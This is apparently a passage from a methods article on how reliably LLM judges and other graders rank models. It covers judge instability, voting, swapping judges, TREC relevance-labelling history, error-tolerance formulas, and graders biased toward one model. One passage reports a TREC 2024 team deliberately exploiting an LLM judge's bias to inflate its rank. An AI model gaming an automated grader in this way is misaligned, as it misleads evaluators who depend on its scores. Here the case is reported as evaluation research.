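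Let d be the share of prompts on which two models get different verdicts against the baseline. In a close race on n prompts, the variance of the gap between the models is about d/n, and the judge's instability between runs accounts for F/n of it. If d is 30% and F is 5%, that instability makes up a sixth of the variance. On 500 prompts, the standard deviation of the gap is then 2.4 points. Averaging 11 runs of the judge lowers it to 2.3. Using the same number of judge calls on 11 times as many prompts lowers it to 0.7, but requires writing new prompts and having the models answer them.

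Re-running the grader makes more sense when the evaluator cannot add test items, when the flip rate is a large part of d, or when the evaluator needs a reliable verdict on each item. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for a published leaderboard, mainly so that readers can see how unstable the judge is.

### What a majority vote removes

A majority vote replaces each verdict with the one that the judge gives most often. Whether this helps depends on how often the judge is right about that particular item:

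| Chance that one run is right | Chance that a majority of 11 runs is right |
|---|---|
| 90% | more than 99.9% |
| 70% | 92% |
| 55% | 63% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 10% | less than 0.1% |

Voting makes the judge's verdicts more consistent but leaves its systematic errors in place. It corrects occasional errors on items the judge usually gets right and discards occasional correct verdicts on items it usually gets wrong, so accuracy against reference labels can go up or down.

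Yagubyan's figure of 11 repeats is the number of votes that reproduced the judge's own 50-run majority 95% of the time, averaged over all questions. Three votes were enough for 90%. On the 15 least stable questions, even 50 votes could not guarantee 95%, because the judge had almost no preference to recover. None of these figures measures how often the majority was correct.

Voting also doesn't correct for anything that stays the same from run to run, such as the wording of the judge's instructions. When Yagubyan rewrote the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Voting doesn't remove a preference for the first answer either, unless the evaluator alternates the order of the answers.

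### Replacing the judge

Changing the judge reveals some of these fixed errors, because a different model may not share them. These errors can be much larger than the run-to-run noise. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), the variance between judges was about 13 times the variance between two runs of the same judge, so the paper recommends adding different judges instead of re-running the same one.

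Ayyagari's data allow the same comparison for rankings. On Arena-Hard, two runs of the same judge had an average Kendall's tau between 0.90 and 0.98. Two different judges agreed less:

| Judges compared | Tau, Arena-Hard | Tau, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | – |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
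| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | – |

Ten models make 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.64 means that the judges order about 8 pairs differently, and 0.42 means about 13. Both values may be low partly because a length limit cut off roughly 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and judges may differ in how they treat unfinished answers. The limit barely affected AlpacaEval answers, and there the judges agreed with each other almost as well as a judge agrees with itself. Even if truncation explains part of the disagreement on Arena-Hard, it still affects anyone using those scores.

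Ayyagari also tested 15 orderings expected in advance, mostly from vendors' model tiers, model generations and public leaderboards. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge. Of the four that other judges overturned, the judges disagreed about the winner in three, and Sonnet 4.5 reversed the fourth in one of its ten runs. Absolute scores depended on the judge even more. On MT-Bench, a third benchmark in the study, the same answers averaged 9.58 out of 10 from Gemini and 7.64 from Sonnet 4.6.

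A longer test does not solve this problem. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between judges adds a term to the error variance that no number of extra items reduces. In simplified form, for n prompts and k judges,

variance of the gap = (prompt variance)/n + (judge variance)/k

The standard deviation in the earlier example was 2.4 points. If the gap between the two models also varies from judge to judge with a standard deviation of 3 points, the total standard deviation with 500 prompts and one judge is 3.9 points. Using ten times as many prompts lowers it only to 3.1, while adding two judges on the original 500 prompts lowers it to 3.0. The last figure assumes that the judges' biases are unrelated. Judges often share errors, so the real benefit of extra judges is probably smaller.

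Agreement can also be much worse on single outputs than on the ranking. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, audited three open judges on 2,000 German-to-English translations from 16 systems. They preregistered their plan and logged 147 amendments to it. The rankings had a tau of 0.683 to 0.717 with official human scores, so each judge reversed 17 to 19 of the 120 pairs of systems. On individual pairs of translations, agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.05 to 0.06), and swapping the order of the two candidates changed 47% to 63% of verdicts. Averaging over many translations still produced a usable ranking.

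Lu and colleagues also tried both remedies. Taking the majority of five votes left 68% to 81% of the spread in each judge's segment scores. Each judge alone left 13 to 15 system pairs with an unstable order, and combining the three reduced this to 9. The combined ranking was no more accurate, as its tau with the human scores was 0.700, slightly below the best single judge's. All three judges are small models from 2024, and stronger judges should do better on single verdicts.

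The same check works for graders that are not language models. On the German-to-English translations, Lu and colleagues replaced BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, with BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare meanings. This reversed the order of 10 of the 120 pairs. In a test of extracting facts from text, corrected labels reversed the order of 88 of 990 pairs of systems. Stricter tests for short Python programs lowered pass rates but did not reorder the three coding models, because their scores were too far apart.

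An evaluator can also keep the same judge and change its role. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) told six models to judge search results in roles such as a domain expert or someone who checks evidence. Rankings from the large models stayed close to the original, while those from smaller models changed more. The changes were mostly in particular types of search system, so a high overall correlation could hide a large shift for one type.

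Two judges that agree may still both be wrong. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built classifiers that used only the surface form of answers. These classifiers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Judges that react to length and format can therefore agree with one another, and with people, without assessing quality. To detect such judges, Chen and colleagues use pairs of edits similar to the planted faults and harmless changes described earlier.

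### The record from search engines

Search researchers have been replacing their graders for decades. At TREC, an evaluation programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, teams submit ranked lists of documents, called "runs", for a shared set of queries. Human assessors label the documents as relevant or not, and the labels determine each run's score. Assessors often disagree, and critics argued that this made the scores worthless.

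In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) found that using different relevance labels changed the scores of retrieval runs but had little effect on their order. In one experiment, described in her slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, she ranked the runs using different combinations of three independent sets of labels for 48 queries. The result also held for other queries, measures and groups of assessors. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) reports that, on a later set of TREC runs, two sets of human labels had a kappa of only 0.52, yet the rankings they produced had a tau of 0.90. The paper suggests a minimum tau of 0.9 for any language model that is to replace the assessors.

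The result also holds for newer search systems based on neural networks. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) relabelled a 2019 TREC collection and found that assessor disagreement did not affect the ranking overall. However, some models scored substantially lower with the new labels, possibly because developers had reused the collection so often that their models had become fitted to the first assessors' reading of the queries.

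Voorhees's finding covers disagreement between competent people, and other kinds of error can do far more harm. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, recalls an experiment that replaced the labels with random selections from the documents the systems had returned, which made the best systems look like the worst. The random labels carried no information about relevance and favoured documents that many systems had found, so a system scored well for resembling the others. The best systems scored badly because they stand out by finding relevant documents that others miss. In her slides, Voorhees similarly advises researchers to prefer a small, fair set of labels to a larger one that may be biased.

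Language models used as assessors at first seemed to fit Voorhees's pattern. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli and colleagues, 2023) relabelled a 2021 TREC collection with GPT-3.5. The top run stayed on top and tau was 0.86 on a common measure, although the new labels separated fewer systems. *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 systems that search Brazilian legal documents. Its language-model judges agreed only moderately with people about single documents (kappas of 0.32 to 0.53), but tau was often above 0.90 for two measures that give more credit to relevant documents near the top of the list. Agreement between the rankings was less reliable for plain precision and recall. In some cases the judge's ranking was closer to the pooled human ranking than an individual annotator's was.

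Those correlations cover whole fields of systems, including weak ones that any grader can spot. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, looked at the top of the ranking. At TREC 2024, 75 runs received labels both from people and from UMBRELA, a judge built on a language model:

| Runs compared | Tau between human and UMBRELA rankings |
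|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 |
| Top 60 | 0.85 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 |

Pairs among the top 20 runs make up only 7% of all pairs but about 30% of the reversals. The run ranked first with UMBRELA's labels came fifth with human labels, and the run ranked first with human labels came sixth with UMBRELA's. The overall tau of 0.89 is of little help to a researcher trying to show that a new system beats the best existing ones.

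It is harder to say how much of the fall to 0.51 is due to UMBRELA. Strong systems have similar scores, so any source of noise will reverse the order of more pairs. People labelled only 27 queries, and Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the differences could be due to chance. They also do not report how well a second group of human assessors would have reproduced the top 20, which is the comparison needed here. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) likewise finds much lower agreement when a correlation gives more weight to the top places, but its human assessors and language model labelled different queries, which by itself lowers agreement. A large comparison described in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) also found weaker agreement on individual queries than on averages.

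There is stronger evidence that some of the errors are systematic. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) found that language-model judges favoured search systems that also used language models to order the results. The judges also missed small differences that were statistically significant with human labels. At TREC 2024, Clarke's team had deliberately exploited this kind of bias by submitting a run that ordered documents using a language model's relevance verdicts. The run came 5th with UMBRELA's labels and 28th with human ones.

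Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA to reorder its results. The search results improved according to human labels, but UMBRELA could no longer rank the systems reliably. Tau fell to 0.63 among the top 60 and to −0.40 among the top five. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels but only between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

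## Calculating the tolerance when errors hit all models alike

An evaluator who knows a grader's FPR and FNR can calculate how often it will put two models in the wrong order, if there is reason to think both rates are the same for every model. In the examples below, "positive" means "correct" and errors are random. Errors that favour one model can distort the ranking far more and need a separate check.

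### The gap shrinks but the luck does not

When all models face the same error rates, the FPR cancels and the expected gap between two models is J times the true gap. The expected ranking is therefore correct when J is above 0 and reversed when J is below 0. At 0, all models have the same expected score. A grader with a negative J is still useful if its users know that J is negative, because, as Collot and colleagues point out, they can flip its verdicts.

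Medical statisticians use the same rule for trials in which a questionnaire sorts patients into responders and non-responders. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) reanalysed a trial of sildenafil with a questionnaire whose J was 0.85. Dividing the observed difference in response rates, 0.34, by J raises it to 0.40. The rule doesn't apply to ratios. In the same trial, correcting for the errors raised the ratio of the two response rates from 3.5 to 18.8, so a claim such as "model A fails half as often as model B" needs a separate calculation.

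On a real test, chance also moves the scores. A model with a true score of 0.80 will rarely get exactly 400 of 500 questions right, and this variation doesn't shrink along with the gap between the models' scores. The order therefore becomes unreliable long before J reaches 0.

### Two models, 500 questions each

Suppose model A has a true score of 0.80 and model B 0.75, and each answers its own random sample of 500 questions. The grader misjudges a share e of correct answers and the same share of incorrect ones, so J = 1 − 2e. For e = 10%, the calculation has four steps:

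1. Observed scores: A's is 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.74, and B's is 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70.
2. Observed gap: 0.74 − 0.70 = 0.04.
3. Standard error of the gap (the typical size of its chance variation): √(0.74 × 0.26/500 + 0.70 × 0.30/500) = 0.0284.
4. Gap divided by standard error: z = 0.04/0.0284 = 1.41. The chance of the wrong order is the area of the normal curve below −1.41, which is 8%. In a spreadsheet, this is NORM.S.DIST(-1.41, TRUE).

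The last column of the table gives the number of questions per model at which the expected gap equals 1.96 standard errors.

| Grader errors | J | Expected gap | Standard error | Chance of wrong order | Questions per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 5 points | 2.6 points | 3% | 530 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 4 points | 2.8 points | 8% | 970 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 3 points | 3.0 points | 16% | 1,900 |
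| 30% | 0.4 | 2 points | 3.1 points | 26% | 4,600 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 1 point | 3.1 points | 38% | 19,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 3.2 points | 50% | no number is enough |

If the evaluator accepts a 10% risk of the wrong order, the tolerance is about 13% errors. One can find it by trying values of e, or directly. Write g for the true gap, n for the number of questions and V for the variance, per question, of the true difference between the models. With separate questions, V = 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.3475. The variance of the observed difference is then J²V + (1 − J²)/2, where the second term is the noise that the grader adds. Setting z to the value for the accepted risk (1.28 for 10%) and solving for J gives

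smallest acceptable J = √[ (z²/2) / (n × g² + z² × (½ − V)) ]

tolerance = (1 − smallest acceptable J)/2

Here the smallest acceptable J is 0.74, which gives the 13% tolerance. The tolerance rises to 23% with 1,000 questions per model and to 30% with 2,000. With 500 questions and a 5% risk, the tolerance is 5%. At a 2.5% risk the formula gives a J above 1, so 500 questions are too few even with a perfect grader.

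When the FPR and FNR differ, the four steps still work with the actual rates, but J alone no longer determines the answer. For example, among three graders with a J of 0.8, one with 10% errors of each kind misranks this pair 8% of the time. A lenient grader with an FPR of 20% and no false negatives misranks it 5% of the time, and a strict one with an FNR of 20% and no false positives 10% of the time. The lenient grader raises both scores towards 1, where chance variation is smaller, while the strict one lowers them towards 0.5, where it is largest. A checker that rejects valid answers is therefore worse for ranking than its J suggests when models get most answers right. False positives do more harm when most answers are wrong.

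### How many questions the test needs

Solving the same equation for n gives the sample size:

n = z² × (variance of the observed difference per question) / (J × g)²

The number of questions needed grows roughly as 1/J², so halving J roughly quadruples it. In this example it grows somewhat faster, because errors also pull the scores towards 0.5, which raises the variance. Going from 0% to 10% errors raises the number from 530 to 970, whereas 1/J² alone would raise it to about 830.

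If the expected gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap will reach the usual threshold for statistical significance only half the time. Replacing 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84 raises the chance of a significant result to 80%, but about doubles the numbers in the table.

A clinical trial offers an outside check on the formula. Its researchers planned to use software to find out from health records whether 2,512 patients had discussed their goals of care with clinicians. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* reports that, with perfect classification, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 points. At 80% sensitivity and specificity, the detectable difference stayed under 10 points, and the formula gives about 9. Simulations in the study closely matched the study's power calculations.

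The true gap is unknown before the test, so g should be the smallest gap that would matter to a decision. Published gaps are often small. *Ask Which, Not How Good* collected 60 improvements from papers that used judges and found a median of 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The smallest differences its four sets of benchmark questions could reliably detect ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points.

### Error bars before and after 2024

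Until recently, developers mostly reported scores without error bars and printed the highest in bold. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought together the standard methods for evaluations: a standard error for each score, a test for the difference between two models and a formula for the number of questions needed. In one example, an evaluation needs about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

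Miller's formulas use the grader's verdicts without correcting them for errors. Standard errors calculated from those verdicts already include the noise from random grader errors, because noisy verdicts vary more, but they don't account for the shrinking of the measured gap between models. A test planned to detect a true 5-point lead with a grader whose J is 0.8 should therefore use 4 points (0.8 × 5) in the formula.

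Correcting the scores afterwards does not recover the lost information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that dividing the observed gap by J also divides the part of its standard error that comes from the test questions by J. The corrected gap is the right size on average, but it is as likely as the observed gap to have the wrong sign.

Related questions make a test less precise, just as they do a calibration set. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error of a real model's score on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. DROP is therefore only as precise as a test with about 1,000 independent questions, so 1,000 is the n to use when calculating a tolerance.

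### Scoring both models on the same questions

Most benchmarks give all models the same questions. This removes some of the luck from comparing two models, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores. V becomes d − g², where d is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right.

Sharing questions helps because models tend to do badly on the same ones. If A and B succeeded independently, d would be 35% and sharing the questions would make no difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. As a rule of thumb, when two models had similar scores, the variance of the difference between them was about the same as the variance of one model's score, or roughly half of what separate questions would give. This would make d about 17.5% for A and B. With a perfect grader and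 500 shared questions, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order would then fall from 3% to 0.4%.

Error bars drawn around each score separately don't show this gain. The 95% intervals here, 76% to 84% for A and 71% to 79% for B, overlap even though the difference between the models is 2.7 standard errors when calculated question by question. Ayyagari avoided this problem by resampling the prompts for all models together. Fiedler recommends calculating the variance directly from the pairs of verdicts, which requires no estimate of d.

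However, if the grader errs independently on each output, its errors remove much of the gain from using shared questions. When both models answer a question correctly, a grader with a 10% error rate gives them different verdicts 18% of the time. At that rate, the chance of ranking the models in the wrong order is 5% with shared questions and 8% with separate ones. At a 30% error rate, it is about 25% either way.

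### Errors in a shared answer key

A wrong entry in an answer key affects both models. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) analyses this for questions with two possible answers. When both models give the same answer, they get the same verdict whether or not the key is right. When they give different answers, a wrong key awards the point to the wrong model. The expected gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e, as before, but the share of ties stays the same, so the errors add almost no noise. The variance of the per-question score difference is d − (J × g)².

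The columns below compare the three cases for A and B, with 500 questions and a d of 17.5% when the questions are shared.

| Errors | Separate questions | Shared questions, independent errors | Shared questions, wrong two-answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 20% | 16% | 14% | 5% |
| 30% | 26% | 25% | 14% |
| 40% | 38% | 37% | 30% |
| **Tolerance at 10% risk** | **13%** | **16%** | **26%** |

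With free answers, a wrong key does even less harm to the order. If the key lists 41 and the right answer is 42, both models lose the point when they are right, and neither is likely to give 41 by mistake, so the question stops contributing to the comparison. Wrong keys on 10% of the questions lower the scores by a tenth, but they affect the order about as much as removing 10% of the questions, which raises the risk from 0.4% to 0.5%.

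This leniency depends on the bad entries being spread evenly. If they are concentrated on the hard questions that separate the models, the test loses more than a tenth of its useful questions. A model that has learned the key's wrong answers from its training data would also gain points that the other model doesn't.

### A list of models

A ranking is completely correct only if each pair of neighbours is in the right order. Suppose four models have true scores of 0.80, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.60 and each answers 2,000 separate questions. At a 10% risk per pair, the tolerances are:

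| Neighbours | True gap | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 points | 30% |
| B and C | 2 points | 4% |
| C and D | 13 points | 42% |

The tolerance for the full order is about 4%, set by the smallest gap. The order of the other pairs is almost certain at that error rate. If the evaluator only wants to know whether A is the best, the tolerance is about 28%. This is slightly below the tolerance for A and B alone because C could also overtake A.

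When several gaps are about equally small, their risks add up. The chance of at least one reversal is at most the sum of the chances for all neighbouring pairs. Ten models have nine such pairs, so a total risk of 10% allows about 1.1% for each. This raises z from 1.28 to 2.29 and requires about three times as many questions. The number of models otherwise matters little, because the chance of reversing a given gap falls exponentially as the test grows. For the same number of labels, Dorner and Hardt's bound allows exponentially more models than the standard calculation. A longer list usually has smaller gaps, which is a more serious problem.

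Small benchmarks may have no tolerance for grader noise. On 100 shared tasks, even a perfect grader would put A and B in the wrong order 11% of the time. Wang notes that leading agent benchmarks often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and that Terminal-Bench, which uses command-line tasks, has fewer than 100.

### More questions, more gradings or a better grader

An evaluator who finds the risk too high can spend more on any part of the test. Take the 500 shared questions again, with a grader that errs independently on 20% of outputs. The risk of the wrong order is 14%. Each of these changes triples the number of gradings:

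| Change | Chance of wrong order |
|---|---|
| Grade each answer three times and take the majority verdict | 5.1% |
| Collect three answers per question and grade each once | 3.4% |
| Use 1,500 questions | 3.0% |

The first row is a best case, in which the grader's errors are independent each time it grades the same answer. If half of its errors recur on every run, the risk falls only to 7.3%.

Fresh answers do almost as well as new questions because they average out both the grader's errors and the model's variation from one attempt to the next. The 3.4% assumes that the models' variation accounts for four-fifths of V, and Wang found that its share on MATH-500 was typically at least that large. On HumanEval, which has only 164 questions, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if we ignore that they answered the same questions. Comparing them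 question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Fresh answers help less if the grader's errors depend on the question, since the grader may then reject all three answers for the same reason.

Dorner and Hardt proved a stronger result for answer keys. If the budget for labels is fixed and sufficiently large, the best way to find the better of two models is to collect one label per question and label as many questions as the budget allows. Suppose each labeller is right 80% of the time. A majority of three is right about 90% of the time, which raises J from 0.60 to 0.79, a factor of 1.32. Using the same labels to cover three times as many questions instead reduces the standard error by a factor of √3, or 1.73. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings on smaller tests and found no exception.

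Their result depends on new questions costing little beyond the label. In this example, collecting three labels per question is better once preparing a question and running the models on it costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label. Agent tasks, which can take hours to write and run, easily exceed that threshold.

The advice also doesn't apply to every use of human raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) studied how many raters and items a reliable comparison needs when each rater's habits persist across items. Accounting for those habits raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. Panels of judges have a similar trade-off. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), adding judges improved the ranking when there were plenty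 of comparisons, but spreading a small number of comparisons over more judges could make it worse because each judge's results became too noisy.

In the example, cutting grader errors from 20% to 7% reduces the risk as much as tripling the test to 1,500 questions. Improving the grader need not be expensive. *Ask Which, Not How Good* scored the same MT-Bench prompts with a generic marking scheme and with the benchmark's own, which has a ten-point scale and reference answers. The benchmark's scheme needed 3 judges instead of 18 to reach a conventional level of reliability, at no extra cost per call. One judge was enough when it compared two answers directly, in both orders, although a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

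Human experts are often the most accurate graders and the most expensive. On shared questions, a judge with 10% errors needs 2.6 times as many questions as a perfect grader for the same risk, and one with 30% errors needs 16 times as many. If an expert label costs 50 times as much as everything needed to add a judged question, even the judge with 30% errors is the cheaper way to find the better model. For certifying a model, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proves that, with large samples, a test based on a judge misses fewer true effects than one based only on direct labels if J² exceeds a threshold. That threshold rises as the certification becomes stricter. Both calculations require knowing the judge's error rates, and the cost comparison also requires those rates to be the same for both models.

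## Checking whether the grader's errors favour one model

A long enough test can make up for large grading errors if they affect all models equally. But a grader that rejects 10% of one model's correct answers and 4% of another's can rank the wrong model first, however long the test is.

### When unequal errors reverse the order

Suppose model A is truly better than model B. With equal error rates, the observed gap would be J times the true gap. Now suppose the grader has a higher sensitivity for B than for A, a higher FPR, or both. With T for B's true score, B's observed score goes up by

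favour to B = extra sensitivity × T + extra FPR × (1 − T)

and the order reverses when

favour to B > J for A × true gap

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gives an equivalent condition for comparing a new version of an agent with the old one. Epidemiologists have used the same arithmetic since the 1950s.

In the earlier example, the true scores are 0.80 for A and 0.75 for B. If the FPR is 10% for both models and sensitivity is 0.90 for A, J for A is 0.8, so the grader must favour B by more than 0.8 × 5 = 4 points to reverse the order. Sensitivity affects only correct answers, which are three-quarters of B's total, so it must be more than 4/0.75, or about 5.3, points higher for B than for A. At that threshold, sensitivity for B is about 0.953 and both models have an observed score of 0.74.

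Errors that the models share make the order easier to reverse, because they shrink A's lead. Each of the last two columns below shows the difference that reverses the order by itself:

| FPR and FNR for A | J for A | Extra sensitivity for B | Extra FPR for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 5.3 points | 16 points |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4.0 points | 12 points |
| 30% | 0.4 | 2.7 points | 8 points |
| 40% | 0.2 | 1.3 points | 4 points |

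If the true scores were 0.30 and 0.25, the last two columns would swap.

When grader errors give the worse model a higher expected score, adding questions makes the wrong ranking more likely. If the grader's sensitivity for B is 0.97, B's expected score is 0.7525 and A's is 0.74. B then comes out ahead 68% of the time with 500 separate questions per model, and 98% of the time with 10,000. With 10,000 questions, ordinary error bars would show a significant lead for B, even though it is the worse model.

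### A reversed comparison on biology questions

Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of college-level knowledge. The models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge read each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether the reasoning was sound and sufficient to reach the correct answer. The answer key supplied the reference labels. A third of the 717 biology questions served as the calibration set and the rest as the test. With Mistral Large as the judge, the results were:

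| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.766 | 0.718 |
| Sensitivity | 0.746 | 0.988 |
| FPR | 65% | 61% |
| J (95% interval) | 0.094 (−0.056 to 0.247) | 0.382 (0.276 to 0.494) |
| Observed score | 0.699 | 0.826 |
| Score after a shared correction | 0.244 | 0.577 |

In the reversal condition, Gemma's true lead of 4.8 points became an observed deficit of 12.7. The judge was poor at spotting wrong answers from either model, but it also rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. Gemma's true lead contributes only 0.094 × 4.8, or 0.5 points, to the observed gap. The judge's higher sensitivity on Qwen's answers favours Qwen by 24.2 × 0.718, or 17.4 points, and its slightly lower false positive rate on them reduces that advantage by 1.3. The predicted gap is therefore about −15.6 points, which differs from the observed −12.7 because error rates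 from the calibration questions only approximate those on the test questions.

Fiedler then corrected both scores using the grader's error rates on Qwen, as a team might do if it had labels for its current model but not for a challenger. The gap grew to −33.0 points, with a 95% interval from −49.3 to −19.4. Dividing by J restores the true gap only if the grader has the same error rates on both models. Here most of the observed gap came from the difference in the grader's sensitivity between the two models, and dividing by Qwen's J of 0.382 multiplied that error by 2.6.

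Using each model's own error rates removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, because Gemma's J was close to zero. Li found the same amplification with coding agents, where correcting a new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error in the gap from 3.8 to 19.5 points and increased the error in 59 of 60 comparisons.

A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also put Qwen ahead, by 11.5 points. Its sensitivity was 0.975 for Qwen and 0.746 for Gemma 3, and the Gemma 3 figure was the same as Mistral Large's. Both judges therefore rejected the same share of Gemma 3's correct answers, which suggests that the cause lies in what Gemma 3 wrote. The judges had to assess the reasoning, but the answer key covered only the letter, so rejecting a correct letter for thin reasoning would count as a false negative.

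### A maths comparison that passed the check

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and putting an interval on the difference. In biology, the difference with Mistral Large was −0.289, and its interval, from −0.456 to −0.125, was well away from zero, a clear warning that J differed between the models.

On 1,290 maths questions, the same check found no clear problem. Mistral Large had a J of 0.397 for Gemma and 0.516 for Qwen, and the interval on the difference ran from −0.253 to 0.016. For the Gemma 4 judge, J was 0.642 and 0.671, with an interval from −0.140 to 0.082. Yet the comparison still failed. The two models were almost tied, with true scores of 0.738 and 0.735, but both judges gave Qwen a statistically significant lead:

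| Judge | True gap (Gemma − Qwen) | Observed gap | After a shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | +0.3 points | −4.6 points | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 points | −3.8 points | −5.7 points |

Sensitivity was again the main cause. Mistral Large accepted 88.7% of Gemma's correct answers and 94.7% of Qwen's, and the interval on that difference did exclude zero (−9.9 to −2.1 points). The interval on the difference in J was wider because J also depends on the FPR, which the evaluator estimates from the smaller number of wrong answers.

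The difference in J has a second weakness, which more labels will not fix. J is the sensitivity minus the FPR, but increasing either one raises the observed score. A grader can therefore be more lenient towards one model and still have the same J for both. Suppose its sensitivity and FPR are 90% and 10% for A, and 95% and 15% for B. J is 0.8 in both cases, but B gains 5 points, enough to overturn the 4-point lead that A would otherwise show.

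Fiedler's engineering questions come close to this case. Mistral Large accepted 36% of Gemma's wrong answers and 20% of Qwen's, and also accepted slightly more of Gemma's correct ones. The two differences partly cancelled in J, and the interval on the difference in J included zero. But both differences raised Gemma's score relative to Qwen's, so a true lead of 1.2 points for Gemma appeared as 9.3. An evaluator should therefore compare the sensitivities and the FPRs as well as J.

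### Length and working habits

Error rates can differ between models even when the grader doesn't know which model it is grading, because models produce different kinds of output. Length is one example. AgentRewardBench is a collection of web-agent runs with expert labels, and *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* reports an earlier analysis of how often three of its judges recognised a successful run:

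| Judge | Sensitivity, shortest third of runs | Sensitivity, longest runs |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.840 | 0.182 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.876 | 0.477 |

The longest group includes runs that hit a length limit. Length may not be what lowers sensitivity, since long runs may also involve harder tasks, and the paper neither reran the analysis nor claims a causal effect. The cause matters less for a ranking than whether some agents have longer runs than others. If 20% of one agent's successes are long and 40% of another's are, and the rest are short, GPT-4o's figures imply sensitivities of 0.78 and 0.68. That difference of 0.10 is about twice the difference that reversed the order of A and B.

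A habit unrelated to success can have the same effect. Li had four judges grade customer-service conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark that counts a task as solved if the company's database ends up in the right state. On the retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 71.1% and GPT-4o solved 62.0%. Three judges also ranked Claude higher but exaggerated its lead. The fourth, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1.

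The company's written policy prohibited agents from calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, averaging 7.4 violations per successful retail conversation, compared with 0.5 for GPT-4o. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, cited the rule in 31.7% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its 236 rejections of GPT-4o's. The rejections that cited the rule were arguably correct, because GPT-6 Sol was instructed to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. The evaluator has to decide whether policy violations should count before calling these rejections errors.

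### A judge's preference for its own family

Judges may also favour their own outputs or those of related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs too low. A judge may score its own answers higher because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores with separate "gold" judgments of quality and counts only the excess as bias.

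Li used expert labels for the same purpose on AgentRewardBench. A Claude 3.7 judge accepted Claude's failed runs 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, and a Qwen judge accepted Qwen's successful runs 10.8 points more often than other agents' successes. Differences of this size could reverse a close comparison. But a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often, and the other 11 of the 14 same-family comparisons showed no clear effect. The Claude result may not be a family preference, since all 15 graders in the benchmark accepted Claude's failures more often than other agents', by 5.0 points on average. Fiedler's result is also evidence against a consistent family preference, because the Gemma 4 judge underrated a model from its own family.

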